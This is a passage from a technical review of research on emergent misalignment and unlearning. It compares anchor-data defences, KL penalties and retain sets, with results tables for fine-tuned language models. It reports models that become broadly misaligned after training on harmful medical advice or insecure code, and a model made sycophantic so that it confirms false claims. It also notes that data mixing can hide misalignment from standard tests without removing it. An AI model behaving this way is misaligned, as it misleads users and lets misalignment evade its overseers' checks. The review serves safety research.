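With ε = 0.1, for example, this keeps 99.5% of x and adds a tenth of y. The loss rose more for the narrow solution at every noise level and in every set-up. The broad solution therefore tolerates more noise, and it also has a lower loss and needs a smaller change. Without the penalty, nothing in the medical data steers training towards the narrow solution.

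The broad solution changed the weights less than the narrow one, but it changed the model's behaviour more. Its KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large on both general and medical questions. A cap on how far the weights can move, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, would therefore tend to favour the broad solution.

It is odd that the broad solution fits the medical data better, since both solutions give bad medical advice. One tentative explanation from the team is that a narrow model first has to recognise that a question is medical, and cross-entropy punishes rare failures heavily. Suppose a broad model always gives the next word of the training answer a probability of 0.90. A narrow model gives it 0.95 on 98% of questions, but misses the medical context on the other 2% and gives it 0.01. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.93, but so is its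 loss:

0.98 × 0.051 + 0.02 × 4.605 = 0.142, compared with 0.105 for the broad model.

The weak point is that language models should rarely fail to recognise a medical question, and the team had not yet tested the idea.

The way the data was made might also matter. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and a fine-tuned model might simply recover that instruction. But Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment when they rewarded bad advice in reinforcement learning, where a model gets only a score for each answer it writes. Such scores carry much less information than a full set of written answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on something already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a similar argument and uses it to explain why the broad solution is so easy to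 reach.

### Selecting general examples by loss

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models doesn't know what they will train on, so it would prefer one anchor set that works for everyone. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) looked for such a set in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They consider the KL penalty fragile because misalignment returns easily without it. They compare interleaving with several methods that need no separate anchors, including a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data.

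They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on insecure code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice. Each dataset supplied 5,400 training examples. The anchors came from the benign part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of questions and answers from many domains. They spread the anchors evenly through the training data, in the same chat format. In the main setting, they added about 270 anchors, or 5% of the number of training examples.

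In the simplest version, they chose the anchors at random. They also developed a score to find the most useful ones. Let L_al be the loss of an aligned model on an example's answer, averaged over the words, and let L_mis be the average loss of several models that they had deliberately made misaligned. The score is

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. A high score means that the answer is much less likely under the misaligned models than under the aligned one. If a model starts to become misaligned in the same way during fine-tuning, its loss on that example rises and the gradient pushes back. An example with a score near zero has about the same loss either way, so it does little to prevent the change.

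The ε is there because the aligned model sometimes gives an answer an unusually low loss by chance, most often when the answer is short. These figures are made up and use ε = 0.1.

| Example | L_al | L_mis | Score without ε | Score with ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Answer that both kinds of model find hard | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Very short answer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.33 |

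Without ε, the short answer would rank first although its loss differs by only 0.04.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, because misaligned models often comply with harmful requests that aligned models refuse. Training on these refusals made the models give more incoherent answers to general questions. Kaczér and colleagues therefore removed answers whose first ten words included terms such as "sorry" or "cannot". They acknowledge that this filter is crude.

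Another version kept the random prompts but replaced the stored answers with ones written by the original aligned model, to avoid teaching the model an unfamiliar style, which might also make its answers less coherent.

By one estimate, scoring 10,000 candidate examples for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, while a hundred fine-tuning runs take about 80 hours. A provider could score the examples once and reuse them.

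### How well did interleaving work?

These are the rates at which the 7B model gave misaligned answers to general questions, with 5% added data. "Selected" means chosen by score, with refusals removed.

| Fine-tuning data | No anchors | Random | Selected | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.58% | 0.30% | 0.79% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 2.33% | 0.79% | 2.54% |
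| Medical advice | 19.75% | 4.42% | 1.48% | 4.50% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 1.38% | 1.26% | 1.63% |

(For the model's own answers, the paper's main comparison appears to give the results for 20% added data. The figures here are the ones that it lists for 5%.)

The rates without anchors are typical. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates from 16.67% to 35% for four models trained on three datasets from the same source as the advice data.

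The anchors barely affected the narrow behaviour. On medical questions, the share of harmful answers was 51.73% without anchors, 52.00% with random anchors and 52.35% with selected ones. Interleaving anchors also did little to stop the model from learning harmless tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language it hardly knew, the model scored 40.3% with selected anchors and 41.6% without them.

More anchors gave more protection, but random anchors had a drawback. Each cell below gives the rate of misaligned answers, then the rate of incoherent answers, for the 7B model trained on medical advice. Without anchors, these rates are 19.75% and 11.21%.

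| Added data | Random | Selected | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.67% / 12.42% | 11.79% / 11.50% | 12.39% / 8.92% |
| 5% | 4.42% / 13.33% | 1.48% / 10.62% | 4.50% / 9.17% |
| 20% | 3.13% / 28.30% | 0.46% / 14.20% | 4.92% / 12.71% |
| 50% | 0.52% / 29.57% | 0.08% / 12.07% | 0.62% / 14.54% |

An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent, so a method that makes the model's answers incoherent can look safer than it is. This effect explains little of the improvement here, because about 4.4% of the coherent answers were misaligned with 20% random anchors, compared with 22% without anchors. The incoherent answers are still a serious defect, and selecting anchors rather than drawing them at random largely avoids them.

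On the 32B model, selection had a much less consistent advantage at 5%.

| Fine-tuning data | No anchors | Random | Selected, refusals kept | Selected, refusals removed | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.18% | 0.83% | 0.21% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| Legal advice | 40.83% | 3.21% | 13.77% | 4.01% | 3.75% |
| Medical advice | 35.42% | 11.33% | 16.74% | 7.89% | 11.38% |
| Security advice | 40.83% | 5.26% | 14.36% | 5.68% | 5.33% |

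Random anchors did slightly better than selected ones for legal and security advice. Anchors selected by score with the refusals kept in did far worse than random ones in all three advice domains. Refusals may score high because they reflect one obvious difference between aligned and misaligned models, while doing little for questions that nobody would refuse. With 20% or 50% added data, selected anchors without refusals beat random ones in every domain.

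Using the model's own answers as anchors kept the 32B model much more coherent than using selected anchors. With anchors at 5%, 0.1% to 4.3% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 5% to 11% for selected anchors. No version combines the score with the model's own answers, though this seems an obvious thing to try.

These results are hard to reconcile with the failed mixtures of Turner, Soligo and colleagues. Their model stayed broadly misaligned with five good examples for every bad one, while Kaczér and colleagues removed most of the effect with one general example for every twenty bad ones. Different standards may explain part of the gap, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues wanted 0%, which a rate of 1.48% wouldn't have met. The medical datasets and the added data also differed. General chat may protect a model better than good advice does, but neither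 study compared the two directly.

### What the selected anchors may miss

The score finds examples that guard against a side effect someone has already produced. Kaczér and colleagues scored examples using only misaligned models that had not trained on the dataset under test. For insecure code, the scores came from models trained on medical, legal and security advice, and the selected anchors still reduced misalignment from 4.01% to 0.30% on the 7B model. Random anchors reduced it to 0.58%, so the score added little in this case.

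One score may also not cover every kind of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the direction in which misaligned training moves a model's internal vectors. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, or essentially none. A score built from misaligned models is even less likely to help with side effects other than misalignment. For example, it gives no particular reason to choose anchors that would stop a model trained on old bird names from behaving as if it lived in the 19th century.

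*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on acceptable answers from a research setting made four models behave worse on privacy-sensitive requests. Adding between 500 and 4,000 safety examples, up to four times the size of the training set, did not reliably reduce the problem. Those examples were a generic sample, so better-chosen ones might still help.

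The form of the anchors may matter as well as their content. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even after another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent immunity disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that the mismatch was in Rao and colleagues' own safe answers, not in the data of the earlier studies.

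If anchors look different from the fine-tuning data, a model can learn to behave well on inputs that look like anchors and badly on inputs that look like the fine-tuning data. The rewritten examples of Turner, Soligo and colleagues make this harder because they copy the structure of the medical data, which general chat examples don't do. *Conditional misalignment* classes the method of Kaczér and colleagues as a form of data mixing, which can hide misalignment from standard tests without removing it. The paper doesn't report a test of the anchors Kaczér and colleagues selected.

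The evaluation was also narrow. The 24 general questions are eight questions in three formats, and every rate for the advice and code datasets comes from a single training run. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/2,400, which suggests 100 answers per question. A rate of 1.48% would then be about 36 answers, which could all come from one question. In the table of medical results, the rate for the model's own answers rises from 4.50% to 4.92% when the number of anchors quadruples, so differences of that size are probably noise. The gap between 19.75% and 1.48% is much too large to dismiss as noise, particularly since the other two advice datasets show similar falls.

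The scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of the scoring with the larger GPT-4o, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same, although some rates shifted. Li and colleagues compared a newer judge, GPT-5.4, with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. They also replaced the usual eight questions with 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, which would be a more demanding test for an anchor set.

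## How similar must anchors be to the inputs they protect?

An anchor set always leaves out some kinds of input, so much of its value depends on whether its protection carries over to them. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested this with deliberately weak anchor sets. In their two main experiments, the anchors numbered less than a quarter of the training examples and didn't properly cover the situations where side effects appeared. They expect real developers to face the same limits.

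### Harmful medical advice

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on harmful medical advice. Like Turner, Soligo and colleagues, they wanted a model that gives bad advice on medical questions and behaves normally otherwise. The anchors were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They compared seven methods.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
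| Mixing | Trains on the anchors' stored answers, with or without extra weight |
| KL penalty | Penalises change in the model's output probabilities on the anchors |
| Representation constraint | Penalises change in the internal vectors that the anchors produce at each layer |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the anchors' gradient |
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer the better of two stored answers |
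| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the anchors in separate adapters, kept at right angles |
| Safe LoRA | Projects the learned change onto directions in which an aligned model differs from its base version |

GPT-4.1-nano scored the answers from 0 to 100. The original Qwen3-8B never scored below 80, so the team counted any answer with a lower score as misaligned. They then plotted misalignment on medical questions, which the training was meant to produce, against alignment on general questions.

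Every method traded learning the medical behaviour against preserving the answers to general questions. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, and training longer improved the KL penalty's results further. Mixing in the anchors made the general answers slightly worse. Giving the mixed-in anchors more weight protected those answers, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. Safe LoRA did worse than the other plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so badly that the team left it off the plot.

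The stored answers may explain why mixing failed. They came from a dataset of answer pairs, in which the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one. In the discussion below the post, the team says some preferred answers aren't well aligned. Mixing trains the model to give those answers, but the KL penalty does not.

Mixing in a more varied safety dataset worked better. The original anchor set had only 221 unique examples, but mixing also worked for Kaczér and colleagues with about the same number of anchors, so set size can't explain why mixing in the original set failed. Variety and answer quality are more likely reasons, though the models and training data also differed.

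### Agreeing with false claims

The second experiment taught Gemma, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. In some training examples, the user asks for the answer. In others, the user proposes an answer, such as 6 for the GCD of 12 and 18, and asks the model to confirm it. The proposed answer is always correct, so the model always agrees.

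Training improved the model's maths, including on remainders, which the data never mention explicitly. It also made the model sycophantic, so it confirmed more false claims about GCDs, other maths, capital cities and medicine. It was more sycophantic on other maths than on capitals or medicine. The team counted only claims about facts that the model gets right when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the agreement.

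The anchors were examples in which the model corrects false claims about capital cities. With these anchors, the KL penalty and the representation constraint looked promising, and gradient projection gave the best trade-off, although results varied widely across six runs. But when Azarbal and colleagues compared anchors from different topics, only GCD anchors reduced sycophancy on GCD questions. Both findings can be true if the plotted alignment score comes mainly from other topics, as the post's stated objective suggests.

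A model could fit the GCD training data either by confirming claims that are correct or by always agreeing. Anchors about capitals rule out always agreeing, but the model could still fit all the data by checking claims about capitals and agreeing with any claim about numbers. A GCD anchor with a false claim directly contradicts this third rule.

In practice, though, a developer who thinks to write false GCD claims has already noticed what the training data lacks and could add it. The team acknowledges that a researcher could have spotted the problem in both datasets by reading them.

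### The colour-labelling task

The third experiment isolates the effect of the anchors' category, using a task that is simple to rebuild. Each input contains the coordinates of a point and a trigger word, and Gemma has to name a colour.

1. Make seven lists of 15 triggers each: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions, and random strings such as "kf4w6ec".
2. Take 12 triggers from each list and pair each one with 20 random points whose coordinates, x₁ and x₂, lie between −3 and 3. Label these 7 × 12 × 20 = 1,680 examples by the original rule in the table below.
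3. Fine-tune Gemma on them with LoRA adapters until it stops improving. The result is the reference model. Check it on new points and on the three unused triggers in each list. Gemma got all of them right.
4. Pair nine positive-emotion triggers with 20 points each, label these 180 examples by the new rule, and fine-tune the reference model on them.
5. Repeat step 4 from the reference model with anchors added. Use either one trigger from another list, which gives 20 anchors, or five triggers from that list, which give 100. Label them by the original rule.
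6. After each run, measure accuracy on unseen triggers from every list.

| Triggers | Colour if x₂ > 0 | Colour if x₂ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, original rule | Green | Blue |
| All other lists, original rule | Orange | Green |
| Positive emotions, new rule | Blue | Orange |

This arrangement fits the result in step 4, where Gemma's accuracy on the six other lists fell to zero. A model that applies the new rule to every trigger gets all six wrong in both halves of the square.

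With one added trigger, such as "pizza", the model labelled that trigger correctly but still failed on other foods and on the remaining lists. A single random string, however, restored much of the lost accuracy on unseen triggers. With five triggers from the list of objects, foods, actions or animals, accuracy rose within that list and then on lists that had no anchors, which the team calls spillover. Accuracy on negative emotions recovered slowly even with anchors from that list, and those anchors rarely helped the other lists.

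This is surprising, because a model that can distinguish "happy" from "sad" should also be able to distinguish "happy" from "pizza". The three-weight linear model from earlier shows how protecting the anchors can fail to protect other inputs. The three entries of an input represent whether it is a word, whether it is an emotion, and how pleasant it is. A positive emotion is (1, 1, 1), a negative emotion is (1, 1, −1), and a food or an animal is (1, 0, 0). Training has to change the output by 1 on positive emotions and by 0 on the anchors, and gradient descent finds the smallest update that does both.

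| Anchor | Update | Change on foods and animals | Change on negative emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A food | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| A negative emotion | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

A food anchor stops the update from using the feature that all words share, so it protects animals too. With a negative-emotion anchor, the model can use the pleasantness feature to cancel the change on that anchor, while three-quarters of the change on foods remains. The example uses invented features and doesn't explain why Gemma recovered so slowly on negative emotions themselves.

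Azarbal and colleagues explain the pattern by semantic distance from positive emotions. Random strings are the furthest away and were the easiest to protect, while negative emotions are the closest and were the hardest. But random strings also had their own colours from the start, which may have made them easier to keep separate. The team didn't measure distance in any of the experiments, and calls the link between distance and success anecdotal.

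### Replacing the retain set

A developer may lose access to the original retain data before unlearning and have to use something similar. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, using ScienceQA, a collection of school questions. They trained Llama 2 7B to forget physics, chemistry, biology and earth science one after another. The usual retain set covered language science and social science. To test substitute data, they trained with one of these two subjects as retain data and tested the model on the other.

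Their own method, MRP, adds a step after selected layers that removes a few directions from the model's internal vectors. Each forgotten subject adds two directions to remove, initially at right angles to the vectors from 200 retain examples. When the retain set contained only language science, accuracy on social science, the held-out subject, fell by less than 0.05 with MRP and by about 0.15 with most other methods.

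When the retain set had both subjects, three of the five competing methods stayed within 0.05 of the original accuracy, so the substitute lowered their accuracy by roughly 0.1. O3 lost about 0.20 with either retain set, so the substitution probably had little to do with its loss. MRP may preserve accuracy mainly because it can change so little of the model. It trains 0.1 million parameters, while the others train at least 4.2 million.

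The overall scores don't reliably show how well a retain set protects the model. Wu and colleagues subtract a score for the forgotten subjects from a score for the retained ones, so better forgetting can raise the overall score even when retention gets worse. After four rounds, NPO scored 0.172 with the full retain set, 0.378 with language science alone and 0.314 with social science alone, but the smaller retain sets are unlikely to have protected the model better.

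The substitute anchors also had the same format as the test questions. Both are multiple choice with the same instruction to answer with a letter, so language-science anchors can protect the ability to answer in that form. Neither the anchors' subject nor the test's is close to what the model had to forget, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions near the border of the forget set.

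### Sixteen degrees of closeness

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh et al., 2026) introduces a test that covers that border, with four topics to forget, including the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Salem witch trials. Gemini 3 Pro wrote retain questions in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness to each topic, and the researchers checked them by hand. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and space missions.

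Half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10 went into the retain set. The other half were used for testing, along with all of tiers 11 to 15, whose subjects the retain set did not cover. These are the percentages of questions that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly after it had forgotten the four topics in turn.

| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 (no anchors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 |
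| Gradient difference | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 |
| NPO | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Primal-dual method of Entesari and colleagues | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 |
| JensUn | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 |
| JensUn++ | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 |

JensUn++, the team's own revision of JensUn, trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten topic and keeps its output probabilities on retain questions close to their original values.

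Accuracy fell most on tier 0 with every method, even though that tier had its own anchors. Gradient difference lost 61% of the original accuracy there, but only 18% on the distant tiers, which had no anchors. With a second model, Ministral 3 3B, most methods lost about the same share of accuracy on tiers 11 to 15 as on tiers 1 to 10. These results can't show how much the anchors helped the distant tiers, because accuracy on distant questions might have fallen little even without any anchors.

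A narrower retain set had a clearer effect. For the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues also trained with anchors from tiers 1 to 5 only. These included facts about Columbia, but they did not protect the facts about Challenger in tier 0, where accuracy fell from 44% to between 0% and 16% with all six methods they tried, including their own. The scores are multiples of 4, which suggests only 25 questions, but a fall from 44% to 0% would still mean going from eleven correct answers to none.

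The colour task and the shuttle questions both suggest that off-target inputs close to the target inputs are the hardest to protect and need anchors of the same kind, while other kinds of anchors can often protect distant inputs. The GCD result fits this pattern, because a false claim about a GCD differs from the training data only in being false. The pattern may also explain why substitutes worked for Wu and colleagues, who tested subjects far from the forgotten ones. It is tentative, because each study defined closeness differently and none varied an input's distance from the anchors independently of its distance from the training data.

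### Words, format and answers

Inputs can be similar in wording as well as in topic. Peleg and colleagues asked models which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The question has nothing to do with spaceflight, but after training with the narrower retain set, models gave a wrong or meaningless answer under every unlearning method except JensUn++. In that training, the word appeared only in the forget set. The model trained with the unlearning method RMU reacted to "Challenger" but not to the lowercase "challenger". A retain set can therefore need anchors that share a word with the forget set, just as it may need the syntactic neighbours described earlier.

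Format can matter more than topic. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three small chat models new facts from biomedical or engineering documents, using 9,600 question-answer pairs for each. The models' replies became shorter, like the training answers. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, the typical length fell from 190 words to 20, and a model might answer a request for a letter with a single sentence. Shi and colleagues then applied the same KL penalty to three kinds of text.

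| Text under the KL penalty | Change in IFEval accuracy (points) | Average decline on five general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| Answers to the fine-tuning questions | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Text that the model wrote with no prompt or chat format | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| The model's answers to general instructions | about −3 | 2.4 |

The unprompted text and the answers to instructions had the same number of tokens, so volume doesn't explain the difference between them. The general instructions applied the penalty to ordinary chat replies, where the damage occurred, but they also covered instruction following, maths and code, which the benchmarks test. The comparison is therefore better evidence that good coverage helps than that protection spreads to new categories.

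The answers matter as well as the questions. When Shi and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with cross-entropy, the average decline was 3.1 points if the stored answers came from the model itself and 7.5 if they came with the dataset. The prompts were the same. *GR-SAP* (2026), which describes a synthetic substitute for undisclosed safety-training data, writes the two parts of the difference as a sum:

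KL(original ‖ substitute) = KL(original questions ‖ substitute questions) + average KL(original answers ‖ substitute answers),

where the average runs over the original questions. The first term is infinite if the substitute never asks a kind of question that the original does, just as the density-ratio bound failed for translation. *GR-SAP* reports that the two sets of questions are similar in meaning and concludes that the first term is small, but sets that are similar overall can still differ in this way.

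A developer could also measure distance inside the model. In a study of emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues ran each test prompt through the model before fine-tuning, took the internal vector at the last token, and compared it with the average vector of the harmful training prompts. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 means exactly reversed rankings. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. They reported results from the best layer for each model and apparently averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate.

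This distance depends on format too. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment on the standard questions fell by 52.5% on average. The distance didn't predict how the harm changed when they paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it. They didn't test anchor sets, but a developer could use the same measurement to find the off-target prompts closest to the fine-tuning data and put those in the anchor set first.

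## What happens to inputs the set never samples?

Standard benchmarks detect side effects only on the inputs they cover, so Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated new questions to test other inputs. They call a question a knowledge hole if it is well formed, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set doesn't contain the answer. The last condition separates side effects from the forgetting the developer wanted.

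Of the four unlearning methods tested, three removed 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, with 817 questions from TruthfulQA as the retain set. The fourth, RMU, removed text about hazardous biology, with WikiText as the retain set.

### Searching for failures

To test for damage close to the forgotten content, a language model wrote harmless questions about keywords from each forget example. If an example explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. A filter removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. This left 161 questions for the first three methods and 105 for RMU.

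To find failures further away, Ko and colleagues trained a question writer, based on Llama 2 7B, by reinforcement learning.

1. Give the writer a seed question, taken from the keyword questions or from questions based on the retain set.
2. Let it write a new question, and let the unlearned model answer.
3. Have a judge model score the result. An invalid question scores 0, a valid question with a gibberish answer scores 10, and other answers score higher the worse they are.
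4. Add a bonus for variety and a penalty for drifting too far from the writer's starting behaviour, then update the writer to raise the total.
5. Keep every question that scored 10 during training, and remove those that are invalid, nearly identical or covered by the forget set.

This produced between 75 and 350 questions per model. The search keeps only failures, so its results don't measure how often a model fails. The paper reports that 98.7% of the questions found for RMU got the lowest possible score, which mostly shows that the search worked. The keyword questions weren't selected by outcome, so they give a failure rate for questions of that kind.

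The table shows scores before and after unlearning. The judge scored answers from 1 to 10, and MT-Bench, a test with open-ended questions, uses the same scale. ARC-easy is a multiple-choice science test. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set. NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts.

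| Method | Keyword questions | Found by search | MMLU | ARC-easy | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 5.9 → 1.1 | 53.5% → 51.2% | 79.9% → 69.2% | 6.7 → 5.1 | 56.0% → 60.7% |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 6.1 → 1.1 | 53.5% → 51.6% | 79.9% → 72.5% | 6.7 → 5.5 | 56.0% → 58.1% |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 1.2 | 53.5% → 53.6% | 79.9% → 77.0% | 6.7 → 6.0 | 56.0% → 57.5% |
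| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 7.7 → 1.0 | 58.5% → 57.4% | 81.3% → 81.2% | 7.3 → 7.0 | 55.3% → 55.3% |

MMLU scores hardly changed with any method, yet between 32% and 75% of the answers to keyword questions got the lowest score. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". Ko and colleagues call the changes on the standard benchmarks modest, which is accurate for RMU but understates the change for LLMU, whose ARC-easy score fell by more than ten points. The multiple-choice format probably explains part of the gap between the MMLU scores and the keyword answers, because a model can still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

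TruthfulQA scores improved with all three methods that used the benchmark as their retain set, and Ko and colleagues think this is probably why. With RMU, which used WikiText, the score did not change. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in total, so the retain set apparently contained the whole benchmark. A developer who judged GAKL by TruthfulQA alone would conclude that unlearning had slightly improved the model, even though three quarters of its answers to the keyword questions were incomplete or gibberish. This mistake is easy to make because the standard definition of the task, which *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) also uses, requires the model to preserve its behaviour on the retain set.

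### Three possible causes

When a model fails on inputs outside the retain set, the set may have been too narrow. The penalty may also have been too weak to protect even the examples in the set, or the model may be unable to lose the target knowledge without losing other knowledge too. These explanations predict different results.

| Cause | What one would see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Inputs in the set keep their answers, but similar inputs outside it don't | Add half of the failures to the set and score the other half |
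| Weak penalty | Inputs in the set lose their answers too | Keep the same set and raise its weight |
| Inseparable knowledge | The lost answers come back only together with the forgotten material | Retrain without the forget set and see whether the same questions fail |

More than one cause can operate at once. Inseparability is the easiest to rule out, because a single model that has forgotten the target and still answers the questions at issue is enough.

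The checkpoints that Ko and colleagues saved while training LLMU suggest that the balance between forgetting and retaining affects how much performance the model loses. After 600 steps, 4% of the model's responses to the forget set were still harmful, and it scored 7.0 on the keyword questions, close to the original 7.3. After 740 steps, no responses were harmful, but the score had dropped to 3.4. The retain set was the same at both points, so its coverage can't explain the sudden drop. The score fell far more during the removal of the last few harmful responses than during the removal of all the others, perhaps because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point.

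The search found failures at every checkpoint, even after 400 steps, when more than half of the responses were still harmful. This suggests that some failures appear early, but a search designed to find failures may find some in any fine-tuned model. Running the same search on a model fine-tuned on harmless data would show how much of the damage is specific to unlearning.

### Does adding the failures close the hole?

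Ko and colleagues tried two repairs on the LLMU model. The quicker one was to fine-tune the unlearned model on the questions it had failed. Ordinary training raised the keyword score to 7.5, but 10% of responses to the forget set became harmful again. With a KL penalty towards the original model, the keyword score rose to 7.2 and the harmful share to 90%. The KL version also made severe failures rarer in a new search, where 15% of the questions found got the lowest score, compared with 89% before the repair. The failures and the forgetting largely disappeared together, as one would expect if unlearning had suppressed the harmful answers by disrupting the model broadly. But the repair had no forget term to keep those answers suppressed, so the result doesn't prove that fixing the failures must undo the forgetting.

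For the slower repair, Ko and colleagues started again from the original model with a new retain set. They kept the set at 817 questions but replaced most of TruthfulQA with 600 questions from the search and 100 keyword questions. They unlearned until no response was harmful, searched for new failures, and repeated the cycle with the newly found questions in the set.

In the first round, the average score on the 100 keyword questions in the set rose from 3.4 to 6.1. The paper doesn't give a separate score for the 61 keyword questions left out, but the overall average implies that it rose from 3.5 to about 6.2. So the added questions seem to have protected others of the same kind, which is evidence that missing coverage was part of the problem. The model could also forget the harmful examples and still answer most keyword questions.

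The 600 questions from the search did much worse. Their average rose only from 1.1 to 2.2, and 62% still scored below 2. These questions were in the retain set, so missing coverage can't explain the low scores. Training may have used them too few times. The original run took 740 steps with a batch size of two, and if the repair run was similar, each retain question appeared fewer than two times on average.

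In the next two rounds, the overall keyword score fell to 2.4 and then rose to 4.7, although the same 100 keyword questions stayed in the set. Chance could account for swings of this size, because in a separate check that trained all of the model's weights, the keyword score averaged 5.2 over three seeds with a standard deviation of about 2. With only one run per round, we can't tell whether one retain set is better than another.

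After every round, a new search found new failures, with average scores between 1.06 and 1.14. Ko and colleagues conclude that fixing some failures reveals or creates others. But they don't report how the previous model answered the newly found questions. If it answered them well, the repair caused the new failures. Otherwise, the failures already existed and the earlier search missed them. The low scores don't show which happened, because every search keeps only questions that score badly.

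### Holes in models that read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in two models that take images and text. The forget set had 6,128 unsafe questions about images, with their answers, and the retain set had the same number of harmless ones from ScienceQA.

Their probes reuse sentence patterns from the forget set rather than keywords. GPT-4o reduced an unsafe answer to either its outline, such as a numbered set of steps, or short phrases such as "fill A with B", then wrote a harmless request around that pattern. In one probe, the user suggests opening a stubborn jar by smashing the lid with a wooden spoon or prying the rim with a butter knife, then asks for more ways. Pairing 15 subject areas with 10 kinds of task kept the topics varied, and the team checked all 800 probes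 by hand.

For each model, the table gives the share of unsafe requests that still produced a harmful answer, then the average quality of answers to the probes on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.0% / 7.17 | 17.0% / 7.19 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 60.3% / 2.85 | 24.8% / 7.13 |
| NPO | 0.0% / 1.00 | 0.0% / 1.02 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 5.4% / 3.96 | 5.6% / 2.67 |
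| RMU | 0.0% / 1.47 | 0.0% / 1.19 |
| SPAR, the team's repair | 0.0% / 7.07 | 80.3% / 7.16 |

RMU is the clearest case. On LLaVA, it removed all the harmful answers and slightly raised the score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, but quality on the probes fell by 79%. The model trained to say "I don't know" refused about a third of the harmless probes. With NPO, the general test scores fell to zero as well, so the damage affected the whole model, not just inputs the set missed. Gradient ascent damaged LLaVA's answers to the probes while removing hardly any harmful ones, so a method can cause this kind of damage even when it fails to make the model forget.

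SPAR is designed to keep the forget loss away from general sentence patterns. It builds on RMU, but runs the unsafe answers through a frozen model, finds the two main directions in its internal vectors, and removes them before calculating the forget loss. This assumes that these directions carry sentence structure and that the harmful content lies elsewhere. SPAR also blanks the image, masks the content words of the unsafe answers, and trains the model to predict the remaining words. The loss also includes an ordinary retain term.

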